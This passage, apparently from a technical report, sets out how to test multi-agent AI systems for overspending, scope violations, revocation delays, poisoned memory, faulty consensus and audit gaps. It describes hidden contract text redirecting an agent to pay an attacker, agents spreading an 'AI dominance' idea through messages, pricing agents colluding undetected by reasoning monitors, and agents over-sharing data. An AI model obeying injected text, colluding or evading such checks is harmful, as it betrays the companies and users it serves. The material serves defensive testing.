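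*FactGate* (2026) uses a shared ledger to limit how much data agents can see. All agents working on a task draw on one budget. The gateway checks the limit and records the new total only if no other request has changed the ledger since the check, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use the last of the budget. In the prototype, however, a person has to approve every delegation, so the evaluation doesn't cover agents that delegate on their own.

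Lost and repeated messages can also cause agents to exceed a budget. If an agent pays $400 and the confirmation gets lost, it may pay again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) represents the budget as credits, each of which only one party can hold at a time. Before paying, the agent reserves credit for one payment, with a maximum charge, a named receiver and an identifier that reveals duplicates. A gateway verifies the resulting permit before it first accepts the payment. Spending stayed within the budget in every sequence of crashes, retries, duplicates, disconnections and late completions that Zhu and Wang evaluated.

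A tester can introduce the same faults while two agents spend from one budget. The report should give both the largest overspend in dollars and how often the agents overspend, since a hundred overspends of $1 may matter less than one of $300.

### Three failures and their metrics

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its authority | The translation agent opens a second contract | Try actions just outside each limit |
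| An agent uses valid authority for a purpose the company did not intend | Text hidden in the contract leads the agent to hire an attacker, within its budget | Plant such text and compare the outcome with the written task |
| An agent uses authority after revocation | The subcontractor downloads the contract after the company has cancelled the job | Revoke permissions during the task and keep trying to use them |

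Useful tests for exceeded authority include a payment of $301, a request made one second after expiry, and one more handover than allowed. The tester should also try an empty resource list and two grants that together exceed the budget, because these can get past software that rejects all the simpler attempts.

A report should give two rates for out-of-scope actions, one for attempts and one for completed actions. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 actions that agents attempt are out of scope, and the verifier stops 29 of them. Only 0.1% of all actions are completed violations, but the 3% attempt rate shows how much the company relies on the verifier. The detection rate, the share of misuses that the controls catch, is 97%. The report should give this rate separately for each of the three failures, because a scope check may catch nearly every exceeded limit but no misuse of valid authority.

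False blocks are legitimate actions that the controls stop. If the false-block rate is 2% per action, a job takes 20 actions, and the errors are independent, about 33% of jobs will have at least one false block. The report should therefore give the share of interrupted jobs as well as the rate per action. It should also describe what happened after the blocks, since a person who has to approve many harmless actions may start approving everything.

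### What the tests of two designs cover

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds attenuation into each agent's credential. The developer declares every capability the agent may ever have, the operator selects a subset, and a registry checks and signs the result. When an agent creates a child agent, a protected kernel checks that the child's capabilities are a subset of the parent's and that the delegation chain isn't too long. The child's credential cannot outlast the parent's, and revoking the parent's credential also revokes those of all its descendants. If an administrator later allows "all tools" by mistake, the agent still cannot use a tool outside its signed limit.

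A child agent must also stay in its parent's tenant, which is usually one organisation's account, so these chains cannot extend to, for example, a translation agent run by another firm. Instead, the two agents open a temporary session that allows only the capabilities they share and that the responding agent's policy accepts. This cautious rule may block legitimate work, since companies often hire an outside agent to do something their own agent cannot. A test should count the legitimate requests blocked in sessions between firms.

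Zou and colleagues argue that the design is secure if the registry and the kernel are secure, but they leave formal proofs, performance measurements and attack tests to later work. *NostrAgent* offers more evidence from a prototype, which rejected attempts to widen a restricted permission and accepted valid narrower ones. Checking time grew in proportion to chain length up to 16 links. These tests cover the verification software but not an agent's judgement about how to use its permissions.

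### Why scope checks cannot settle intent

Suppose the contract contains hidden text that tells the translation agent to hire a particular subcontractor, which belongs to an attacker. The agent pays the attacker $250 and shares the contract. Its permission covers both actions, so the scope check passes. If the agent had picked the same subcontractor for good reasons, the check would have received the same inputs, so it must return the same result in both cases, however well it is written.

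Zou and colleagues place this kind of misuse outside the scope of their protocol. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between having valid permission for an action and the action serving the task, and point out that delegation can widen the gap between the two. One agent may have permission to read a confidential contract, a second to summarise whatever it receives, and a third to publish summaries. None of them exceeds its authority, but together they publish confidential terms. The tester has to compare the final outcome with the written task, because checking each step separately would miss the problem.

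Narrower permissions help up to a point. If the company names the subcontractor in advance, a scope check will catch the attacker. But the company then has to choose the subcontractor itself, which removes much of the reason for delegating, and the check will wrongly block every sensible change of plan.

Matched pairs are a good way to test whether a control can recognise misuse. In each pair, the agent takes the same action under the same permission, once because the task requires it and once because of an instruction in planted text. A control that checks only whether the permission covers the action will block both or neither, so its detection rate across the pairs will equal its false-block rate. A control that is usefully sensitive to purpose will have a higher detection rate than false-block rate.

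Zhu and colleagues describe several controls that use more than scope. Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. StruQ keeps trusted instructions separate from outside data, and ACE separates planning from execution. However, a control that judges purpose has to interpret the task, and if the request is vague, such as "get this contract ready for France", it may block actions the user wanted or allow ones the user did not.

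Early benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent showed that text returned by a tool could redirect agents with access to email, banking or travel bookings. The Microsoft tests described earlier showed that newer models can still be misled in this way, though how often may depend on the setting. A low misuse rate in one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about an agent with different tools and counterparties.

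### How long a revoked permission keeps working

The revocation delay for a permission, as for a registry entry, lasts until the last verifier stops accepting it. In *NostrAgent*, the issuer publishes a replacement record marked as revoked. Any verifier that later finds this record rejects the whole chain below it, so one message can cancel the permissions of the translation agent and all its subcontractors. In a local test, the revoked version appeared on all three relays (the servers that store and forward these records) after a median of 337 milliseconds.

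This measures only the first part of the delay. The relays don't synchronise with one another, and a verifier with a stored copy may keep accepting a revoked permission until it refreshes that copy. Checking permissions offline makes the system more robust but slows revocation.

Stolen keys take longer to deal with because the old key keeps working for a grace period after the owner switches to a new one. This period, one hour by default, gives news of the change time to spread, but it also lets a thief keep using the old key. Permissions issued under the old key then become invalid and the owner has to reissue them, so an honest subcontractor in the middle of a job faces a false block. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists delegations among the things that a key change preserves.

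The tester should revoke permissions before work starts, halfway through, and while a payment is pending. Each time, the original holder and every agent below it should keep trying to act. The verifiers should include one that uses a stored copy of the permissions and one that is temporarily disconnected. The report should give the longest delay before a revocation took effect and the value of the actions accepted during that delay. Even instant revocation cannot recover a contract file that the subcontractor has already downloaded.

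### When more trust means more exposure

Agents also decide how much to share with one another, and trust can affect that decision. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had one agent ask for help from another that held sensitive information. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needed the team's total payroll cost, which doesn't require names or individual salaries. The researchers generated 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, with trust set to low, default or high. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final output went beyond the minimum necessary information. With AgentScope, the main software framework in the study, the rates were:

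| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this increase was built into the experiment, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent guarded information and how much detail it gave. The results therefore show what happens when a system relaxes its checks for trusted partners, which is a realistic design, but they don't show that trust alone makes agents careless. Each scenario averaged fewer than five conversations per trust level for each combination of model and framework, so results for single scenarios are rough.

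The evidence that trust improved the agents' work is weaker. Xu and colleagues report higher task success at higher trust, but the figures in their example, in which Llama-3-8B rises from 0.05 and 0.22 to 0.71, are identical to that model's over-exposure rates. The example therefore cannot serve as separate evidence of a benefit.

The second metric, authorisation drift, is the variance of the over-exposure rate across the three trust levels. Of the three frameworks tested, DeepSeek had its lowest drift on AutoGen, but its over-exposure rate there rose from 38% at low trust to 56% at high trust. AutoGen would look like the safest framework if judged by drift alone, even though it exposed too much at every trust level.

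Over-exposure also varied by type of request, occurring in 41% of cases with urgent or out-of-scope requests and 20% with impersonation attacks. Xu and colleagues suggest that openly malicious requests are easier to recognise. A tester who uses only obvious attacks could therefore underestimate how much an agent discloses when a colleague makes a polite, urgent request.

The study tested two defences on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. Splitting sensitive information among several agents reduced Llama's over-exposure at high trust from 71% to 38%. It also raised over-exposure at low trust from 5% to 15%, partly because the metric counted the extra messages as slight exposure. Adding a guardian agent to review disclosures reduced the high-trust rate to 36%. With either defence, both models still over-exposed information in more than a third of high-trust conversations.

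A tester can separate the effect of trust from that of looser rules by keeping the permission and the disclosure rules fixed and changing only what the agent hears about the other party's reputation. If the agent discloses more when the reputation is better, it is treating a good reputation as permission.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose a system that recalculates permissions after every interaction. It tracks five kinds of trust, including factual reliability and cooperative behaviour. An agent keeps a permission only if its combined score is high enough and it meets a separate minimum for each kind of trust the permission requires. In a simulation, an agent that stayed cooperative while its factual reliability collapsed lost its permissions within a few interactions. The simulation used numerical signals instead of working language-model agents,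 and it assumed the system had an informative check for each kind of trust. A few interactions may also be enough for an agent to spend a budget or copy a contract before it loses its permissions.

The separate minimums matter more than the paper's main proof suggests. If a permission requires a combined score of 0.8, and that score is the harmonic mean of the five kinds of trust, weighted equally, the proof doesn't guarantee that an agent loses the permission until trust in its factual reliability falls below 0.16. With a separate minimum of 0.7 for factual reliability, the agent would lose the permission as soon as that trust fell below 0.7.

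## Testing information exchange and collaboration

Once it has permission, the translation agent looks up legal terms in a shared glossary, asks a subcontractor about French law, and sends the result to other agents for review. The glossary or the subcontractor can be wrong even when every agent stays within its permissions, and the reviewers can agree on a mistake. A tester therefore has to vary the information agents receive and, in separate experiments, the group that judges it.

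### What a signature proves

Suppose the subcontractor reports in a signed message that a contract needs three months' notice under French law, when the correct figure is two. The signature is valid, the sender is who it claims to be, and the message is recent, but the figure is wrong. The signature check would pass with either figure, because it tests only whether the text matches the signature. Recording the message on a blockchain wouldn't help either because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a blockchain cannot determine whether information is true.

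Four properties of a message therefore need separate tests:

| Property | Meaning | Test message | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody changed the message after signing | Notice period altered on the way | Signature check |
| Provenance | The record of origin and changes is correct | Genuine text with a false source attached | Comparison with the named source |
| Freshness | The content is still current | Signed message from before a change in the law | Date or version check |
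| Truth | The content matches the facts | New false statement, correctly signed | Independent check of the content |

As with misuse of authority, a report should give a separate detection rate for each row.

### Altered, stale and incomplete messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents in 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80% failed. The researchers then looked for silent failures, in which the work continued without any immediate warning. For failed runs with complete records, the silent share was:

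| Fault | Silent failures |
|---|---|
| Evidence missing from an otherwise valid message | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence message lost or too late | 0% |

Tests that only drop messages would miss the problem of incomplete ones. Incomplete messages are harder to detect because they still read normally, while a lost message leaves a gap that software can detect.

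Some tasks required the expected evidence to support the result, so a run could fail even with the right answer, and the 80% is therefore not a rate of wrong answers. In a follow-up test, every run in one arrangement succeeded despite the faults, yet in 97% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. A test should therefore record both the final outcome and what each agent accepted.

The most harmful fault depends on the task. In the same arrangement, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs, while missing evidence caused 53% of shopping runs and all the software repairs to fail. A company therefore can't assume that the worst fault in a published test will also be the worst for its translations.

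Agents can recover from corrupted evidence by requesting a fresh copy, but only if the fault doesn't affect the route the copy takes. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted only the first evidence message in a chain of agents, checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued all 18 runs, but it rescued none when they also corrupted the replacement. Testers should therefore attack the recovery route too.

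### Poisoned memory and how far it spreads

A false entry in the shared glossary can do more harm than a false message because it can mislead every later task that uses it. To test for this, the tester plants a false entry during one task and then runs other tasks without any further attack. *MemoryDojo* (2026) ran this kind of test on five memory systems. On its two measures of how often the planted content reached later tasks, the highest rates were about 46% and 21%, with large differences between systems. Traces of the planted content also appeared in entries other than the original. The tester should therefore delete the original entry and rerun the later tasks, because entries derived from it may continue the attack.

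Blocking agents' access to memory may not stop harmful goals from spreading between them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents without access to the memory tool passed on such goals through shared files.

Measuring how far false content travels requires more than counting wrong outcomes. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also measures how many agents adopt a false claim, how large the cascade becomes, and the claim's reproduction number, a measure borrowed from epidemiology. Here it is the average number of agents that adopt the claim from each agent that holds it. When this number is above 1, the claim spreads until no new agents are left to adopt it, which happens quickly in the paper's six-agent system. A small test can therefore measure early spread but can't show whether a claim would keep spreading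 through a large network.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used agents' memory files to measure whether they had adopted an idea from another agent. Six agents worked on a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an idea, such as whale protection or the dominance of AI over humans. That agent could only send direct messages. After 30 turns, a language model read each agent's memory file and classified the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread.

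The idea also spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had optimised their messages for the network in which the first agent could contact everyone, so an attacker who optimised for the restricted network might do better. The memory file is also an imperfect measure of infection. DeepSeek had a low infection rate for another idea because it didn't write to the file, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited capability. Tracking messages, memory and actions together is safer.

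Tests also need to run long enough for errors to show symptoms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. The shortest gap was two steps, so checking only the step after each error would have revealed no symptoms.

### Withheld evidence

Agents can also fail by not sharing useful facts. Suppose three reviewers must choose between two translations. All of them know that the first is cheaper, and each has found a flaw in it that the others missed. Any reviewer alone would choose the first, but the three flaws together make the second the better choice.

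Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts it for agents and compares the group's answers with two baselines. A single agent that receives all the facts shows how well the group could do, and the agents' choices before discussion show how much they can work out alone. If the single agent is right 90% of the time and the group only 50%, the group loses 40 percentage points because it doesn't share its facts or doesn't use them. Evaluators can separate the two explanations by checking the message log to see whether each private fact reached the other agents.

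This failure can occur without an attacker. Human groups spend more time on facts that everyone already knows than on facts that only some members know, and *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models show many of the same failures. To measure the effect of deliberate withholding, the tester can tell one reviewer to hide its fact and compare the group's result with that of a group of honest reviewers.

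### Chains, stars and full connection

The arrangement of the agents affects how an error spreads. In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the one before it, so a later agent may correct an error before it reaches the end. In a star, all messages pass through a leader agent, which can filter out a worker's mistake or pass its own on to every worker. In a fully connected group, every agent receives the error immediately, but also receives any correction.

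Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off with six GPT-3.5 agents in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and removed connections step by step until only a chain remained. Their index of how often the group's answer became wrong was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the fully connected group. They also gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the group had got wrong. The index of how often this corrected the group's answer was 10.5% higher in the fully connected group. Accuracy was highest with an intermediate number of connections. The index gives less weight to agents with many connections, so the raw differences were probably larger.

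*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared a star network with a fully connected one, using four GPT-3.5 agents on mathematics problems. A faulty agent reduced accuracy from 36% to 28% or 30% in the star, and from 28% to 16% or 20% in the fully connected network, depending on the type of fault. In a different system from the same study, accuracy also depended on which agents were faulty. With one type of fault, it was 16% when only the agent solving the problem was faulty, 14% when the critic was faulty too, and 2% when the solver and planner were faulty. Testers should therefore corrupt each role in turn instead of reporting only the share of faulty agents. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the size of these effects may differ with current models.

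Zhou and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their agents completed 53% of faulty runs when a second route carried the evidence directly to the deciding agent, compared with about 3% in a plain chain or a hierarchy. Much of this advantage follows from the design, because the second route carried the evidence as it was before the fault. The advantage was less than one percentage point when an earlier fault affected both routes, so extra connections help when they carry independent information.

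### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

Classical theory guarantees that ordinary deterministic programs can reach agreement, using a suitable procedure, if fewer than a third of them are faulty. Groups of language models often fail to do so. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on any number that one of them had initially proposed. With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. With the larger of the two models tested, merely warning the agents that some participants might be malicious reduced the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

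The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one sharply reduced agreement, mostly by stalling the group until time ran out. The groups rarely settled on an invalid number, but this is weak evidence that attackers can't steer a decision, because the malicious agents had instructions to prevent agreement rather than to promote a particular result. The voting rule also made stalling easy. Ending the discussion required votes from two thirds of all agents, so if four malicious agents refused, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop.

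*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found failures to agree in settings where agreement is possible under classical theory. Adding a classical filter that discards extreme values restored agreement in fully connected groups. The filter works for prices or scores, but it has no obvious equivalent for two conflicting readings of a contract clause.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports the opposite result, with groups performing well even when six of seven agents were malicious. One likely reason is that its tasks included school mathematics problems, in which an honest agent can work out the answer and ignore the others. The number game has no correct answer, and the agents only have to agree. The share of faulty agents that a group can tolerate is therefore meaningful only for a stated task. A report should also state what the attackers were trying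 to do.

### When inspectors make the same mistake

Suppose five inspector agents review each translation and the majority decides whether the company accepts it. Each inspector is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 0.8^5 \approx 0.94$$

If all five inspectors always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one inspector alone. If the two situations are equally likely, the majority is right 87% of the time, halfway between the two rates.

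Testing inspectors individually can't distinguish these cases, because each inspector scores 80% in all of them, but counting the documents that two inspectors both get wrong can. Any two inspectors will both be wrong on 4% of documents if their errors are independent, 12% in the mixed case, and 20% if they always err together. In a test with 200 documents, that would be about 8, 24 or 40 documents.

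Adding more inspectors helps less than it seems. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of *N* agents that are right, when each is right with probability *p* and the average correlation between two agents is *ρ*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

In the mixed case, *ρ* is 0.5. By this measure, five inspectors provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide less than two. Malicious inspectors do more damage. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer and the rest err independently, the majority is right 82% of the time. If two always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only 51% of the time.

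Real models tend to share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. A group of the five most accurate models may therefore be less varied than it appears.

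The tester should measure the benefit of variety by comparing five copies of one model with five models from different developers, giving both groups the same documents and instructions. The models should have similar individual accuracy so that the effect of variety can be separated from that of quality. The tester then compares both groups with the 94% expected if errors are independent. If each group inspected a separate sample, distinguishing 94% from 87% with 80% power would take about 260 documents per group. Using the same documents for both usually requires fewer.

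Agents that run different models can still rely on the same faulty source. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents false information in six arrangements. When all agents received the same error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the same error. The inspection test should therefore vary the glossary as well as the models, which gives four conditions: same or different models, with shared or separate glossaries.

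### Measuring trust by the checks an agent skips

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measures an agent's trust in a partner by when it stops paying to check the partner's work, such as that of a translator it hires every week. Skipping a check saves money but exposes the agent to the partner's mistakes, so that choice is better evidence of its trust than a statement that the partner is trustworthy.

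In Chen's game, four agents try to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each agent solves one arithmetic puzzle to get one part. It can't see the others' answers, only who has endorsed them. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to check another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Survivors keep their remaining coins if the team escapes.

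Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, the partner, follows a script that determines when it is wrong. The baseline for each model is the same model without memory of earlier games, which separates trust from general caution.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, partner always right | Checks, partner wrong in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at partner, no memory | Share, partner wrong in game 1 |
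|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

Four models clearly came to trust a reliable partner, reducing their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checks less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this smaller reduction is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed its checking.

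A mistake in the first game kept some of this trust from forming. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at the partner, while the two Claude models continued to spread theirs across the team. Chen says that checking after an early failure was well above the level for a trusted partner, but Sonnet's average was the same in both conditions. To see whether failures could break established trust, Chen had the partner perform well for three games and then fail twice. Opus's average rose from 1.3 checks to 2.5, and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9.

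Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and the timing of the failures mattered. After failures in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner. After failures in games 1 and 5, it aimed only 24% at the partner, although the last failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that after two failures in a row, the agent forms a simple story that its partner is unreliable and carries that story forward in its memory. The total number of checks was almost the same under both schedules, so clustering the failures mainly changed whom these models checked.

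GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition, between 2.6 and 3.8 coins per agent per game. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.7 and 1.2. It spent its coins on checks and volunteered about half as often, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. Its caution did prevent misplaced trust, since in the conditions with partner failures, a wrong password killed roughly 5% of GPT-5.1's agents and less than 1% of Flash's. But Flash was penalized for delay far more often than checking saved it. The ranking of the other models depended on the partner's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.8 with a reliable partner but 1.9 after two early failures, while Sonnet fell only from 3.1 to 2.7.

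### From the game to deployed networks

Chen's experiment shows that some models adjust how much they check a partner's work based on its record, that they do so in different ways, and that a tester can measure this before deployment. It doesn't show how often these models would trust the wrong partner in a real market. The puzzles are simple arithmetic, the results come from five or ten runs per condition, and the partner has no motive to cheat. A dishonest translator could do good work on small jobs until buyers stop checking, then cheat on a large one. The game also doesn't show that trusting agents do better in general. Flash's caution might be the better policy in a network where a wrong translation does much more harm than a late one.

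The tester also needs to know what checks and undetected errors cost, because the memoryless baseline can't show whether an agent trusts the right amount. If a check costs €6 and reliably finds errors, and an undetected error costs €300, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2%. The tester can give the purchasing agent one translator that is wrong on 1% of jobs and another that is wrong on 5%. A well-calibrated agent would learn to skip most checks on the first and keep checking the second. To test for the dishonest strategy, the tester should add a third translator that is reliable on small jobs and fails on the first large one.

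### Marketplaces and collusion

In a marketplace, an agent can make a poor choice even when every message is true. *Magentic Marketplace* found that customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, whichever of the tested models they used. As a result, responding quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers only when search worked perfectly, and results became much worse as the market grew. A tester can measure the bias by sending the same proposals in several random orders and counting how often the choice changes.

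Sellers' agents may also keep prices high together. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term autonomous algorithmic collusion for prices that AI systems push above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how far prices rose above the level expected if each seller simply made its best response to the others in a single round:

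| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents on models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |

A patient agent gives more weight to future profits. Differences between agents weakened collusion, and pairing language models with an older type of learning algorithm prevented it. Using a variety of models may therefore help reduce both shared errors and high prices. However, the 21% increase suggests that using models of different sizes isn't enough.

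Agents may charge high prices because they are colluding or because they are bad at setting prices. To distinguish the two, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests for enforcement, that is, whether sellers punish a rival who undercuts them. Suppose three translation agents charge €136 for work whose competitive price is €100. The tester makes one of them charge €110 for a few rounds. If the others cut their prices sharply and raise them again once the first agent returns to €136, they are behaving like a cartel. But they may also cut prices just to win back customers, so the test needs a comparison in which a new seller outside the group charges the lower price. Reading the agents' reasoning can't replace this test, since monitoring it failed to detect collusion in earlier work that the paper cites.

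## Testing audit and settlement

Suppose the company pays €500 for a translated contract and later discovers that the notice period is wrong. The translation firm blames its subcontractor, and the subcontractor blames the shared glossary. An audit test should show whether an outsider could resolve the dispute from the records, and a settlement test should show whether the company pays the right party, once, for work that meets the terms.

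### What the records must contain

| Question | What the record needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The original request and every rewording of it | The company's order and the purchasing agent's instructions |
| Who authorised it? | The permissions in force at the time | The chain from the company to the subcontractor |
| Who acted? | The identity and software version behind each action | The agent that supplied the notice period |
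| On what information? | The content the agent read, with its source and date | The glossary entry as it stood that day |
| With what result? | The output, acceptance, payment and any correction | The translation and the €500 payment |

Payment protocols record authorisation much better than the information behind a purchase. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a merchant signs the final order. Two other signed documents, called mandates, authorise the purchase and the payment. Both mandates contain a hash of the order, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the order. The merchant and the payment processor then return receipts. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these documents leave out the product listings, tool results and messages that led the agent to the order. An investigator can therefore prove that someone authorised a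 purchase without being able to tell why the agent chose it.

If the user is absent, the agent signs the final mandates with its own key. That signature proves the user's authorisation only together with an earlier mandate in which the user approved the key and set limits, so the record needs both the signature and the earlier mandate.

### Integrity, completeness, order and linkage

A hash on a blockchain, like a signature, shows that a record hasn't changed, not that it was true or complete. If the translation firm logs a delivery that never happened, the log will still match its hash whenever someone checks it.

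Logs are much less likely to be complete for longer tasks. Suppose a task has six actions and each has a 95% chance of being logged. If omissions are independent, the log will be complete for 0.95⁶, or 74%, of tasks. With 20 actions, it will be complete for 36%. If one logging server handles all the actions and is down for 5% of tasks, the omissions all fall in those same tasks, and the other 95% have a complete log.

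Logging each action at both ends makes a complete record more likely. If the sender and the receiver each miss 5% of actions independently, both miss the same action only 0.25% of the time, and 98.5% of six-action tasks have a complete record. These figures assume that omissions are accidental, but a firm whose agent has misused its authority has a reason to delete the record of that misuse. The tester should therefore compare the logs with a separate copy of the network traffic, and report completeness separately for clean and attacked runs.

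The order of events can be unclear because clocks on different servers differ. Suppose the company's server records a revocation at 14:00:03 and the document server records a download at 14:00:05. If the clocks may differ by four seconds, nobody can tell from these times which came first. Hashes can help, because a record that contains another record's hash must have been written after it. The tester can set one clock wrong and see whether an investigator still gets the order right.

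Records are hard to link across organisations because each organisation usually logs only its own part of a job, under its own job number. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls reach. No single organisation's records cover these failures either. In AP2, the shared hash links the order to both mandates, and each receipt refers to its mandate. A delegated job needs a similar identifier, carried through every subcontract. The metric is the share of handovers that an investigator can match between two organisations' logs without either one's help.

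### The audit test

The tester plants known faults, such as a false glossary entry or an expired permission, and lists the agent and step responsible for each. To confirm that the list is right, the tester replays each failed run without the fault, as in the propagation test. An investigator who hasn't seen the list then receives only the records that an outsider could obtain, and has to name the responsible agent and step.

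The report should give the share of cases in which the investigator correctly identified the responsible agent, the faulty step, and both. It should compare these scores with those of simple guesses. If the translation agent is responsible for 60% of the planted faults, an investigator who always names it will score 60% on identifying the agent. Some runs should contain no fault, or fail because of an outage that was nobody's fault, to measure how often the investigator wrongly assigns blame.

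A second investigator should examine the same cases with complete records. If investigators find the agent in 90% of cases with complete records but only 60% with the available records, missing records probably explain most of the difference. If they find it in 60% of cases either way, better logging is unlikely to help much.

Language models can also investigate failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the decisive step. Current models may do better, but an investigator in an open network may have to work with incomplete logs from several firms. Before relying on an automated investigator, testers should measure its accuracy on faults they have planted themselves. They should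 also include some naturally occurring failures, since planted ones may be easier to recognise.

### From commitment to reputation

Settlement begins when the two agents commit to a price and terms, and a third party may hold the money. The translation agent then provides proof of execution, and the purchasing agent accepts or rejects the work. The purchasing agent pays after this, although many services require payment before delivery. Either side may dispute the outcome. Finally, the marketplace updates both agents' reputations.

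Evidence for one of these steps is easy to mistake for evidence of another:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the work | Signed delivery with a hash of the file | Whether the translation is correct |
| The work met the terms | Results of the agreed acceptance check | Whether the check covered what the buyer needed |
| The money moved | Bank or blockchain record | What the payment was for |
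| A party is liable | The contract and applicable law, applied to the records | Facts that the records don't establish |

Four faults cover most of what can go wrong. In a non-delivery test, a translation agent takes the money and sends nothing or an empty file. In a double-payment test, the tester delays a payment confirmation and sees whether the purchasing agent pays again. In a false-acceptance test, a translation agent submits work with known errors, and in an unfounded-dispute test, a buyer rejects work known to be good. The report should include how often each fault succeeds and how much money the victim has lost once any dispute is over.

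### When payments and deliveries do not match

Under x402, a protocol for paying for online services, a server answers a request with a price and the agent resends the request with a signed payment. A company called a facilitator usually checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain. The check takes milliseconds and settlement takes seconds, so a server that delivers after the check but before settlement may never receive the money.

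*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* and Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, tested what happens in that gap and whether a payment is tied to the service it was meant for:

| Fault | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
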